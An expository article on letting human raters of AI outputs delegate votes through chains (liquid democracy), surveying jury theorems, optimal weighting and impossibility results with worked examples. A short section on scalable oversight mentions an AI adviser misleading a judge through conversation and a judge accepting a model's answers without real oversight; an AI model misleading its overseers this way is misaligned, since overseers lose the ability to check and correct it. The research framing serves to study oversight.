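# Delegation chains among human overseers of AI and the concentration of judgment

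## Human raters, AI oversight and transferable votes

Companies that develop AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs, and use these verdicts to train or evaluate models. The simplest way to combine the verdicts is direct voting, in which every rater judges the item and each judgment counts once. Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each voter may either vote or hand their vote to another voter, who may hand it on. On a rating panel, a rater who felt unqualified to judge an item could give their vote to a colleague they trusted. Nearly all research on such transfers concerns elections, organisations and laboratory groups, so applying its results to raters of AI outputs is an inference.

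### What raters do, and where their judgment runs out

Much of a rater's work is comparing two answers to the same question and marking the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce the kind of answers raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can also judge debates, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides which side to believe. In other cases, they check one part of a larger task, such as a single step of a long proof, and leave the rest to other people or AI assistants.

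Training on human feedback depends on raters recognising a good answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a model trained this way learns from the supervisor's immediate reaction, which may differ from what the supervisor would want with fuller understanding. If raters cannot follow a proof, they may rate a wrong one written in a confident tone as highly as a correct one, and training then rewards the confident tone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI outputs too difficult or too numerous to check unaided.

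Debate is the best-known proposal. The idea is that a model has an incentive to tell the truth if its opponent is likely to expose a lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, giving a calculator to some of the arguing models but not to the judge. Debate gave truthful argument a larger advantage over false argument than any other method they tested. A judge that could question a single adviser did worse on this measure than a judge with no help, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The judge was a small language model, GPT-4o mini, so the result provides little direct evidence about human raters.

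Debate changes what a judge sees before giving a verdict. Transferable votes would leave that alone and change whose verdicts count.

### Origins of liquid democracy

In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of 38 papers, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos list what a voter can do in liquid democracy: vote directly, delegate, choose different delegates for different topics, pass on votes received from others, and take a delegation back. These features accumulated over more than a century.

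The usual starting point is *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), by Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote fiction as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson was concerned that in districts with several seats, a popular candidate's surplus votes were wasted because they did nothing for his allies. He proposed making each vote the property of the candidate who received it, "to use for himself, or to transfer to other Candidates". In his example, a district fills five seats, and any candidate with 10,001 votes is sure of one. Three allies hold 15,000, 8,001 and 7,500 votes. Only the first would win alone, but their combined 30,501 votes are enough for all three to win seats.

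*Pirates in Wonderland* (2021), a theoretical paper on liquid democracy, traces the voter's option to delegate back to this pamphlet, which seems to give the pamphlet too much credit. In *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, Behrens (2017) observes that candidates transferred the votes in Dodgson's scheme and that ordinary electors could not decide an issue themselves. Behrens also finds no explicit mention of a vote being transferred more than once.

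The idea of letting voters choose between voting and delegating dates from the 1960s. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that citizens could either represent themselves or pick a representative, whose voting power would equal the number of people who had picked them. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, proposed that citizens vote from a computer console at home or name a proxy, much as shareholders do. They could keep the proxy for as long as they liked and withdraw it from one hour to the next. Miller expected most people to vote on major issues themselves and leave minor ones to someone else.

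Behrens credits the computer scientist Bryan Ford with adding chains in about 2002. Ford's aim was specialisation. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) describes how his proposal let delegates who chose not to sit on a committee pass their voting power to someone they trusted who did. Ten years earlier, Green-Armytage had given a reason for chains: a voter may know nobody who has read every version of a trade bill, but their proxy, or their proxy's proxy, may know such a person. Similarly, a rater may have no chemist among their colleagues but know someone who does.

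The name is younger than most of the ideas, and *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) concedes that it has no standard definition.

### One vote through a chain

Suppose seven raters must decide whether a model's answer to a chemistry question is correct. Ana is unsure and hands her vote to Ben. Ben now holds two votes, doubts his own knowledge of chemistry, and passes both to Chloe. Chloe adds hers and passes all three to Dev, who reads the answer and judges it.

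| Rater | Action | Votes held | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Delegates to Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Delegates to Chloe | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | Delegates to Dev | 3 | 0 |
| Dev | Judges the item | 4 | 4 |

The four form a delegation chain with Dev as the final delegate. A final delegate's weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own, so Dev's weight is four. The three raters outside the chain judge for themselves with a weight of one each. The weights still add up to seven, but four is a majority, so Dev's verdict is the panel's verdict whatever the other three think. Ana chose Ben and may never have heard of Dev. The version that Green-Armytage proposed sets no limit on how many times a vote can move like this.

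Anyone in the chain can change the result. If Ben decides to judge the item himself, he keeps Ana's vote and his own, so he and Dev each have a weight of two. Five people's judgments then count instead of four, and none of the five can settle the matter alone. If Ben doesn't judge it and Dev neither judges nor delegates, all four votes in the chain go uncounted.

### Cycles

Now suppose that Dev is also unsure and delegates to Ana. The delegations then form a circle in which nobody judges the item, so the three remaining raters decide for all seven. Critics of liquid democracy have often raised this problem, and designers have dealt with it in several ways.

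One way to deal with delegation cycles is to make them impossible. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) let voters delegate only to people more competent than themselves, so a chain of delegations cannot return to its start. This works in a theorem, but to enforce it a company would need to know how competent each rater was, and if it knew that, it might have less need for delegation.

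In LiquidFeedback, a voting program that German developers released in 2009, a delegation applies only when the person who made it does not vote. Behrens (2015), in *Circular Delegations*, argues that delegation cycles are a "nonexistent problem" because as soon as one member of the cycle votes, that person's own delegation lapses and the others' votes pass to them. *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, also by LiquidFeedback's developers, goes further and describes a cycle as a joint endpoint for the chains that lead into it.

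How often a vote delegated in a circle gets counted depends on how often the circle's members vote. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six voters. A, B and C delegate in a circle, D and E delegate to each other, and F delegates to nobody. If only A and F vote, A has a weight of three, F has a weight of one, and the votes of D and E go uncounted. A, B and C vote with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so none of them votes only about 11 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8). D and E vote with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so neither votes 63 percent of the time. Both still do better than they would alone. E's vote, for example, counts in 37 percent of elections instead of 10 percent.

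Brill and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, voters who pick their fallback delegates strategically will form cycles. Once nobody wants to change delegate, each connected group of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle. However, voters in the model want delegates with similar views, and the model has no measure of whether a delegate is right. A fallback rule would suit raters who work in shifts or see only some of the items, but it sends the cycle's votes to whichever member happened to judge the item, who may be the least competent.

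Voters can also rank several delegates, so that if the first choice leads into a cycle, the system tries the next. *Unravelling Expressive Delegations* (2023) recounts that Ford suggested such lists partly as an answer to cycles, and *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) reports that an experiment at Google used them. Behrens objects that any ranked scheme that respects voters' choices in even the simplest cases, and meets a few other basic conditions, either treats people who delegate differently from people who vote directly or permits negative voting weight, where support for an option can count against it. Behrens helped to write LiquidFeedback, which does not use ranked lists, and so has a stake in the argument. These defects would probably matter more in an election than on a rating panel, where equal treatment of raters is not an end in itself.

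### Arrangements that resemble delegation

Organisations already have ways to send hard questions to better judges, and most don't involve transferring votes. They differ from liquid democracy in who chooses the judges.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the judge | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid democracy | Each rater | Final delegates, according to the votes they hold |
| Routing to experts | The employer | The experts whom the employer picks |
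| Escalation | The reporting line | The supervisor |
| Weighting by record | Nobody, since every rater judges | All raters, the more accurate ones more |

An employer who routes chemistry questions to chemists relies on what the employer knows about the staff. In escalation, a rater decides that an item is too hard but doesn't choose who takes it, because the supervisor is already assigned. A platform that weights raters by their record still collects a judgment from everyone. Liquid democracy draws on what raters know about one another. Ben may know that Chloe once worked in a pharmacy, which isn't in the employer's files, but the employer may have figures on Chloe's past errors that Ben has never seen.

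Grossi and colleagues separate models in which a central authority coordinates delegations from models in which delegations arise from individual decisions. A platform that suggested delegates to its raters would fall somewhere between the two.

### A model of accuracy

Judging whether delegation helps requires a standard of success. Much of the voting literature lacks the kind needed here because it treats votes as expressions of preference. Kahng and colleagues study a case closer to a rater's, in which one of two alternatives is correct and success is measured by the probability that the majority picks it.

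In the basic model, then, an item has a yes-or-no answer, and one of the two is correct. (Items with no correct answer, such as which of two poems is better, fall outside it.) Rater *i* has a competence *pᵢ*, the probability that this rater judges the item correctly. Raters' judgments are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Each rater who judges has a weight *wᵢ*, and the panel's verdict is correct when the raters who judged correctly hold more than half of the total weight. Under direct voting every weight is one. The gain from delegation is

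gain = P(correct verdict with delegation) − P(correct verdict under direct voting).

A positive gain means that delegation made the panel more accurate.

Accuracy is a narrower goal than good oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a judge who accepts whatever answer the AI model argues for. The model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so this judge would be accurate but provide no oversight. A final delegate who accepted the model's answers could likewise produce a positive gain without providing oversight.

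The model also describes a single decision, whereas raters judge many items and learn over time whom to trust. According to tallies by Grossi and colleagues, none of the papers they surveyed studies a setting with both a correct answer and delegations that change over time.

The effect of delegation is hard to predict even for a single decision. Green-Armytage argues that voters who know how well informed they and others are will delegate only when doing so reduces their own expected error, and that letting delegates delegate in turn reduces it further. This is persuasive for each voter individually, but a panel is often more accurate than its members because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. Four raters who rely on Dev lose that benefit because they all repeat Dev's mistakes.

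Suppose that, in the panel of seven, Dev's competence is 0.8 and everyone else's is 0.55. Under direct voting, the panel is right if Dev and at least three of the other six are right, or if Dev is wrong and at least four of the six are right, which happens about 68 percent of the time. With the chain in place, Dev decides alone and is right 80 percent of the time, a gain of about 12 percentage points. If the other six instead have a competence of 0.7, direct voting gives the correct verdict about 89 percent of the time and the chain still gives it 80 percent of the time, a loss of about 9 points. In both cases, Ana, Ben and Chloe are right that Dev is the best judge on the panel. The open question is when the better judgment of the people who receive votes makes up for the judgments that no longer count.

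## How much weight a better rater deserves

The oldest result on this question is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns the effect of group size and does not cover delegation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. An odd number of people choose by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. They judge independently, and each has the same probability of choosing correctly. If that probability is above one half, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct verdict approaches one as the group grows. If it is below one half, larger groups do worse.

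The encyclopedia compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses can easily come out wrong, but over many tosses the bias shows. For *N* raters of competence *p*, the panel's accuracy is the probability that at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 of them are right:

accuracy = Σ C(*N*, *h*) · *p*^*h* · (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *h*), summed from *h* = *m* to *h* = *N*,

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* raters out of *N*. For raters of competence 0.6, the formula gives these values:

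| Raters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.787 |

A single rater with an accuracy of 0.75 is therefore more accurate than a panel of nine, about as accurate as a panel of eleven, and less accurate than a panel of fifteen. Each added pair of raters improves the panel less than the pair before. Expanding from one rater to three adds 4.8 percentage points, while expanding from thirteen to fifteen adds 1.6.

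Few rating panels would meet the condition of equal competence. The calculations below assume independence, although that is doubtful too, since people who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake.

### The optimal weight

When members of a group differ in competence, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five people with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, while either of the two best people alone would be right 90 percent of the time. The group does better still, at 92.7 percent, if the two best people decide whenever they agree and a majority of the other three decides whenever they don't.

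The general rule is to give each rater a weight of

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The fraction is the rater's odds of being right, so the weight is called the log-odds. Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), a paper about people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and he and Grofman later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. No other way of combining the votes is more accurate if the judgments are independent, the competences are known, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

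Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Suppose some raters call an answer correct and the others call it wrong. If it is correct, the chance of getting exactly those votes is the product of *p* for each rater who said "correct" and 1 − *p* for each who said "wrong", where *p* is that rater's chance of being right. If it is wrong, *p* and 1 − *p* swap places. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the product of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), for the raters who said "correct", over the same product for those who said "wrong". The best verdict is the one with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the rule is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the logarithm of their odds.

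A rater who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.10, the natural logarithm of those odds. A rater who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41, so the better rater deserves about 2.7 times the weight. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

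A rater with accuracy 0.75 deserves only 2.7 times the weight of a rater with accuracy 0.6, even though it takes a majority vote of eleven of the weaker raters to match the stronger one. This is because the eleven rarely all agree, and opposing votes of equal weight cancel out, leaving the correct side ahead by only 2.2 votes on average. When three weaker raters do agree, the odds that they are right are about 3.4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the stronger rater. So if all three disagree with the stronger rater and nobody else votes, the panel should side with the three.

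A rater's optimal weight doesn't depend on who else is on the panel, which Shapley and Grofman call counterintuitive. But whether the rater can outvote the others depends on their weights too. On a panel with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member's weight (0.85) exceeds the other two combined (0.61), so the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the best member's weight is still 0.85, but the other two now have a combined weight of 1.02, so simple majority becomes the best rule.

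### One better rater among nine

Suppose a panel consists of one rater of competence 0.75 and eight of 0.6. These are invented competences, and the results are arithmetic rather than measurements of people who rate AI outputs. Under direct voting, the panel is right if the best rater and at least four of the eight are right, or if the best rater is wrong and at least five of the eight are right:

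0.75 × 0.826 + 0.25 × 0.594 = 0.768.

Now let some of the eight delegate to the best rater.

| Raters who delegate | Best rater's weight | Raters who still judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 0.768 |
| One | 2 | 8 | 0.783 |
| Two | 3 | 7 | 0.778 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 0.762 |
| Four or more | 5 or more | 5 or fewer | 0.750 |
| None, with optimal weights | 2.7 times the others' | 9 | 0.791 |

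One delegation to the best rater makes the panel more accurate than direct voting. A second reduces that gain, and a third makes the panel less accurate than direct voting. With four delegations, the best rater holds five of the nine votes and decides alone.

Optimal weights change the verdict only when the best rater and three others disagree with the remaining five. The five win under direct voting, but the four win under optimal weights because 1.10 + 3 × 0.41 is more than 5 × 0.41. This split occurs on about 16 percent of items, and the side with the best rater is right in 57 percent of those cases. The whole advantage of optimal weighting over direct voting, about 2.3 percentage points, comes from these items.

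If the best rater had three votes and all eight others still judged, accuracy would be 0.791. Delegation cannot reach that figure because it raises one rater's weight by removing other people's judgments. When the best rater gets three votes through two delegations, accuracy is 0.778. Three votes is still the right weight for the best rater among the seven people who still judge, so the entire shortfall comes from the two missing judgments. With three delegations, the best rater also has too much weight, and the six people who still judge reach 0.762 instead of the 0.769 they could reach with optimal weights.

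The possible gains from weighting are modest throughout. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) suggest, based on work that was then unfinished, that optimal weights improve little on a simple majority vote when groups are large.

### Estimating competence

To use optimal weights, a company would need to know how good its raters are. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) identify this as the difficulty with optimal decision rules and propose working from voting records. Berend and Kontorovich study experts who have each already answered some questions with known answers. They point out that when competence has to be estimated, no single rule is best for every set of competences the experts might have.

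Rough estimates may be good enough, however. In the nine-rater example, any weight for the best rater between two and four times the others' produces the same verdicts, so the company could estimate the best rater's competence anywhere from 0.70 to 0.83 without changing any of them. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the share of questions answered correctly minus one half. If the records matched the true competences, this would give the best rater a weight of 0.25 and the others 0.10 each, a ratio of 2.5, well inside the range. But on 20 test questions, a rater with a competence of 0.75 would typically score within about 10 points of 75 percent, and so could easily look no better than a rater with a competence of 0.65.

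Many AI outputs have no answer key. In such cases, Grofman and colleagues propose weighting people by how often they agree with the majority, minus one half. On the nine-rater panel, the best rater agrees with the majority on about 72 percent of items and each of the others on about 66 percent, partly because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. The resulting weights differ by a factor of only 1.4, too little to change any verdict. Comparing each rater with the majority of the other eight raises the factor to about 2.1, which is just enough to change one.

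Delegation needs no such records, but knowing who the best rater is does not tell the others how many votes that person should have.

### Why sensible delegations add up to too many

A delegation changes the verdict only when the vote is close and the person who delegates would have disagreed with the best rater. For the first of the eight to delegate, the best rater must have three supporters and five opponents, including the person delegating. The three supporters cancel three of the opponents, which leaves the best rater against two raters who are each right 60% of the time. The best rater's odds of being right are 3 to 1 and the pair's combined odds are 2.25 to 1, so delegating makes the verdict more likely to be right.

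After that, a second delegation changes the result only when the best rater has two supporters and five opponents. The supporters offset two of the opponents, which leaves the best rater against three people whose combined odds are 3.4 to 1, and moving the vote does harm. By the same count, the best rater overrules four people at the third delegation and five at the fourth.

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for a panel with an odd number of voters and one expert. If twice the weakest voter's log-odds is more than the expert's, delegation cannot improve on having everyone vote. Here twice the weakest voter's log-odds is 0.81 and the expert's is 1.10, so delegation could make the panel more accurate. If the eight had a competence of 0.65 instead, the first figure would rise to 1.24, and even a single delegation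 would make the panel less accurate.

None of this is obvious to a rater deciding whether to delegate. Mooers and colleagues observe that someone who knows their own accuracy and the expert's will naturally compare the two, and that delegating would always be right if only those two people were involved. Being asked whether to delegate doesn't prompt them to consider how many others are delegating too. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, separates competence at judging the issue from competence at delegating, which requires knowing something about the other voters, so a rater could be good at one and poor at the other.

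In the nine-rater example, each of the eight could reason correctly that delegating would raise the panel's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.783 if nobody else delegated. If all eight act on that reasoning, accuracy falls to 0.75. They would do best if exactly one of them delegated, but they cannot arrange this without coordinating. If each instead delegates with the same probability, without knowing what the others will do, the best probability is about 13 percent, which gives an accuracy of 0.775. Above about 31 percent, the panel does worse than if nobody delegated. In the laboratory experiments by Mooers and colleagues, people delegated far more often than was best for their groups.

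## Why delegating to better judges can lower accuracy

On the nine-rater panel, too many delegations to the best rater lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The loss can be far larger on a big panel, where direct voting is often close to perfect, so there is more accuracy to lose.

### A thousand raters and one expert

Suppose that 1,000 raters, each with a competence of 0.55, don't know one another but all know one expert with a competence of 0.7. Their network of acquaintances is a star with the expert at the centre. If everyone votes directly, the panel is right when at least 501 of its 1,001 members are right. On average about 551 are right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is wrong less than one time in a thousand. If everyone delegates to the expert, the panel is right 70 percent of the time. Its accuracy falls by about 30 percentage points even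 though every rater delegated to a better judge.

Most of this loss appears long before everyone delegates.

| Raters who delegate | Expert's share of the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 5% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 81% |
| 150 | 15% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70% |

When 150 people delegate to the expert, the other 850 still judge for themselves, but the expert in effect decides alone. The 850 cast about 468 correct votes on average, 33 short of a majority, and they rarely make up the difference when the expert is wrong. More generally, if a share *s* of a large panel delegates to one person and everyone else has competence *p*, that person's mistakes usually become the panel's mistakes once (1 − *s*)*p* falls below one half. This happens when about 9 percent delegate if *p* is 0.55, and when about 2 percent delegate if *p* is 0.51.

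### The impossibility theorem

Kahng and colleagues (conference paper 2018, journal version 2021) asked whether any reasonable way of delegating avoids such losses. In their model, raters form a network and can delegate only to someone they are connected to who is more competent by at least a fixed margin α. This favours delegation, since nobody gives a vote to a worse judge.

The theorem concerns local delegation rules, under which a rater's choice depends only on the people the rater is connected to. For example, "Pick a better neighbour at random, if you have at least three" is a local rule, but "Delegate to Dev unless Dev already holds 50 votes" is not, because votes can reach Dev through people the rater isn't connected to.

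Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule to have two properties. A rule does no harm if its losses vanish as panels grow, meaning that for any ε > 0 there is a panel size beyond which the gain is above −ε on every network and for every set of competences. A rule has positive gain if, for some fixed γ > 0, every large enough panel size has at least one network and set of competences for which the gain is above γ.

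Positive gain is easy to achieve. If a panel has 500 raters with a competence of 0.4 and 500 with a competence of 0.56, direct voting is right only about 9 percent of the time because the average competence is below one half. If each weaker rater delegates to a different stronger one, the stronger raters cast two votes each, and the panel is right more than 99 percent of the time.

The difficult part is ensuring that delegation does no harm. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* that direct voting on a large panel approaches certainty of a correct decision when average competence is above one half, so delegation must also approach certainty to avoid lowering accuracy.

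The theorem is that no local rule has both properties. A simplified version of the argument, for raters who know which neighbours are better but not by how much, takes three steps:

1. Take any local rule with positive gain. It must sometimes lead people to delegate, because otherwise its gain would always be zero. So there is some local situation, such as having five neighbours of whom two are better, in which a rater delegates with a probability above zero. Say that it is 4 percent.
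2. Now build a huge panel in which nearly everyone is in that situation and the two better neighbours are the same two people for everyone. No rater can tell this panel from one in which each rater has a different pair of better neighbours. Each therefore still delegates with a probability of 4 percent, and the two experts end up with about 4 percent of all votes, however large the panel is.
3. Give the ordinary raters a competence of 0.51 and the experts 0.7. Direct voting is almost certain to be right on a large enough panel. But both experts are wrong on 9 percent of items, and the correct votes then come to only about 49 percent of the total (0.96 × 0.51). Making the panel larger doesn't reduce this 9 percent, so the rule does harm.

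Berinsky and colleagues similarly describe the original construction as one in which a constant number of voters receive a majority of the delegations, no matter how many voters there are.

A worst-case theorem like this shows that harm is possible under every local rule that can improve accuracy. It doesn't estimate how common the harmful networks are, so such networks could occur in most rating panels or in none. Berinsky and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, who helped prove the theorem, object that the negative conclusion "relies heavily on worst-case modeling assumptions", and they instead study voters who delegate at random.

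Strnad defends testing voting methods under generous assumptions, arguing that a method that performs poorly even then is unlikely to be useful. That reasoning only partly applies here, because Kahng and colleagues make generous assumptions about whom people trust but worst-case assumptions about who knows whom.

### When the right choice depends on strangers

Giving raters more information about their neighbours doesn't remove the problem. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, let a rater's choice depend on the exact competence of everyone the rater is connected to. Their network has one expert, a group of followers who can delegate only to the expert, and outsiders who are connected to nobody. The followers are equally competent and see the same things, so any rule that uses only this local information gives each of them the same probability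 of delegating. Whether they should delegate depends on the outsiders, whom they cannot see.

Suppose there are 100 followers with a competence of 0.5, an expert with a competence of 0.6, and 100 outsiders whose votes are certain. A correct verdict requires 101 of the 201 votes.

| What the followers do | Accuracy if all 100 outsiders are wrong | Accuracy if 66 outsiders are right and 34 are wrong |
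|---|---|---|
| Nobody delegates | Almost 0% | 99.9% |
| Each delegates with probability 0.5 | Almost 0% | 61% |
| Everybody delegates | 60% | 60% |

If all the outsiders are wrong, the correct answer needs every one of the other 101 votes, which is realistic only if the expert casts them all. Even if each follower delegates with a probability of 0.99, accuracy is only 36 percent. If 66 outsiders are right, the correct answer needs just 35 more votes, which the followers almost always supply by judging for themselves. No single probability of delegation works well in both cases.

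Caragiannis and Micha prove that for every local rule there is a panel on which either direct voting or full delegation to the expert is more accurate than the rule by at least 1/2 − α − δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small. When the margin α is also small, the rule loses nearly 50 percentage points of accuracy. This result is stronger than the original theorem because the loss is so large and because the rule can do worse than full delegation as well as direct voting. The panels are also more artificial. Berinsky and colleagues call them degenerate, which seems fair, since real raters are not certain to be right or wrong and such finely balanced outsiders would be a coincidence.

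### Delegating to a less competent rater

Everything so far accepts the assumption that people should delegate only to better judges. Caragiannis and Micha show that this can itself be a mistake. In one of their examples, a five-person panel includes one person who is always right. The other four have these competences and options:

| Rater | Competence | Can delegate to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Nobody |
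| 3 | 0.7 | Nobody |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Direct voting is right 79.5 percent of the time. If raters 4 and 5 both delegate to rater 3, the best judge available to them, accuracy falls to 70 percent because rater 3 then holds three of the five votes. Accuracy is highest when rater 5 delegates to rater 3 and rater 4 delegates to rater 2, even though rater 2 is less competent than rater 4, because this keeps the votes divided. Raters 2 and 3 then have two votes each, and either can form a majority with the person who is always right. The panel fails only when raters 2 and 3 are both wrong, so its accuracy is 85 percent.

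In a second example, delegating to a slightly less competent rater raises accuracy by concentrating votes. Of 201 raters, 100 are always wrong, so the correct answer wins only if the other 101 all vote for it. Those 101 form a star, with 100 raters of competence 0.99 around a centre of competence 0.98. Direct voting is right only 36 percent of the time. If the 100 raters around the centre delegate to it, only the centre has to be right, and accuracy rises to 98 percent.

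Less extreme competences can produce the same reversal if circumstances change after people delegate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) considers a public report that comes out between the delegations and the vote. Half the voters have a competence of 0.6 regardless of the report. The other half have a competence of 1 after one kind of report and 0.3 after the other, and the two kinds are equally likely. This second group's average competence is 0.65, so they look like the better judges. On a large panel, direct voting is right only about half the time, because the second group's errors make the majority wrong when the report misleads them. If each voter in the second group delegates to a different voter in the first, accuracy approaches 100 percent.

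Finding the best delegations is also computationally hard. Caragiannis and Micha prove that even a coordinator who knows the whole network and everyone's competence has no efficient method that always comes within 1/16, or about 6 percentage points, of the best achievable accuracy. This result holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They question whether voters acting independently could do better than such a coordinator.

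### The case for the defence

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that this critique has little or no relevance in the real world. Caragiannis and Micha had argued that someone with a competence of 0.1 is confident in the wrong answer and would regard a colleague with a competence of 0.7 as badly misinformed. So in their model, people who are usually wrong delegate only to people who are wrong even more often. Butterworth and Booth answer that people delegate out of trust, usually before they have seen the question, when they have no opinion for a delegate to confirm. For example, a mathematics student who struggles with a problem would still choose the professor.

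This is a reasonable account of delegation, and it probably fits a rater who delegates all chemistry items without reading them. The numerical evidence for it is weaker. Butterworth and Booth estimate that 99 percent of delegations fall outside the critics' model, extrapolating from records of the German Pirate Party, which used LiquidFeedback. Those records don't distinguish standing delegations from those members made after considering an issue.

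More importantly, the theorem holds even if the estimate is right. The proof works when followers have a competence of one half and the expert is better, as in the example with 100 outsiders, where everyone who delegates does so to a better judge.

Butterworth and Booth also argue that harmful structures would be small pockets in a large network, where Condorcet's jury theorem would ensure a correct result. But the theorem assumes that each person has one vote, which may not hold under delegation. In the star with one expert, adding more raters of competence 0.55 brings the accuracy of direct voting closer to 100 percent but leaves full delegation at 70 percent, so delegating loses more accuracy as the network grows. The example with a slightly less competent centre also gets worse with size. If the group that is always wrong and the group around the centre both double to 200, the accuracy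 of direct voting falls from 36 to 13 percent. Average competence in that example is just below one half, so the theorem does not ensure a correct result.

They also suggest that a mirror image of this network would occur equally often and cancel its effect. In the mirror image, 100 raters are always right, 100 have a competence of 0.01, and the centre has a competence of 0.02. Direct voting is right 64 percent of the time because a single correct vote from the weak group is enough. But the centre is now a better judge than the weak raters, so they can all delegate to it if the margin α is small enough, and accuracy then drops to 2 percent. The mirror image is therefore another case in which delegating to a better judge does harm.

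Bad networks may still be rare, as Butterworth and Booth believe, but neither they nor their opponents have data on how often such networks occur. Butterworth and Booth also rely on "sensible constraints" such as a limit on each delegate's weight. A limit would prevent the loss in the star network, but enforcing it requires information from beyond a rater's own neighbourhood, so the rule is no longer local and the theorem doesn't cover it.

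Their answer to the hardness result is more convincing. They argue that liquid democracy only needs to produce better results than the system it would replace, even if its delegations aren't the best possible. They add that voters will learn which delegates have been wrong and move their votes, but this requires somebody to find out the correct answer. For the AI outputs that raters find hardest to check, the answer may never become known, so a poor delegate could keep everyone's trust.

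### Which networks are safer

Delegation that is dangerous on some networks may be safe on others. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studies local delegation rules on several kinds of network. Under the paper's main rule, a rater delegates to a randomly chosen better neighbour, but only if enough neighbours are better.

They prove that this rule does no harm on a complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else. The threshold explains much of the result. If the 1,001 people in the star all knew one another, each rater would still find only one person who was clearly better, so nobody would delegate if the threshold were even a few dozen. When many people are better, choosing among them at random spreads out the votes. The rule is technically local because it depends only on a rater's neighbours, but on a complete network the neighbourhood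 is the whole panel.

The panel's accuracy depends heavily on the number of experts. If each of the 1,000 ordinary raters knew ten experts with a competence of 0.7 and delegated to one at random, the panel would be right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one expert. With 100 experts, it would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Chatterjee and colleagues obtain similar results for three other kinds of network:

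| Network | Condition for doing no harm |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same number of neighbours for everyone | Enough of a rater's neighbours are better |
| Everyone has many neighbours, and the number grows with the panel | At least two-thirds of a rater's neighbours are better, and no competence is close to 0 or 1 |
| Nobody has more than a few neighbours | No competence is close to 0 or 1 |

They also prove that, on a complete network, the rule raises accuracy by at least a fixed amount for every large panel where average competence is slightly below one half and enough people delegate. When average competence is above one half, a large panel has almost no accuracy left to gain.

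The result for people with few neighbours is much less useful than it looks, because it allows so few neighbours. Each delegation raises competence by at least a margin α, so when α is 0.1 a chain can have at most ten steps. But if each delegate receives delegations from three people, ten steps can give the final delegate about 59,000 votes (3¹⁰). To rule this out, Chatterjee and colleagues require that nobody have more than *n*^(α/(2 + ε)) neighbours on a panel of *n* people, for some ε above zero. When α is 0.1, that limit is about two neighbours even on a panel of a million.

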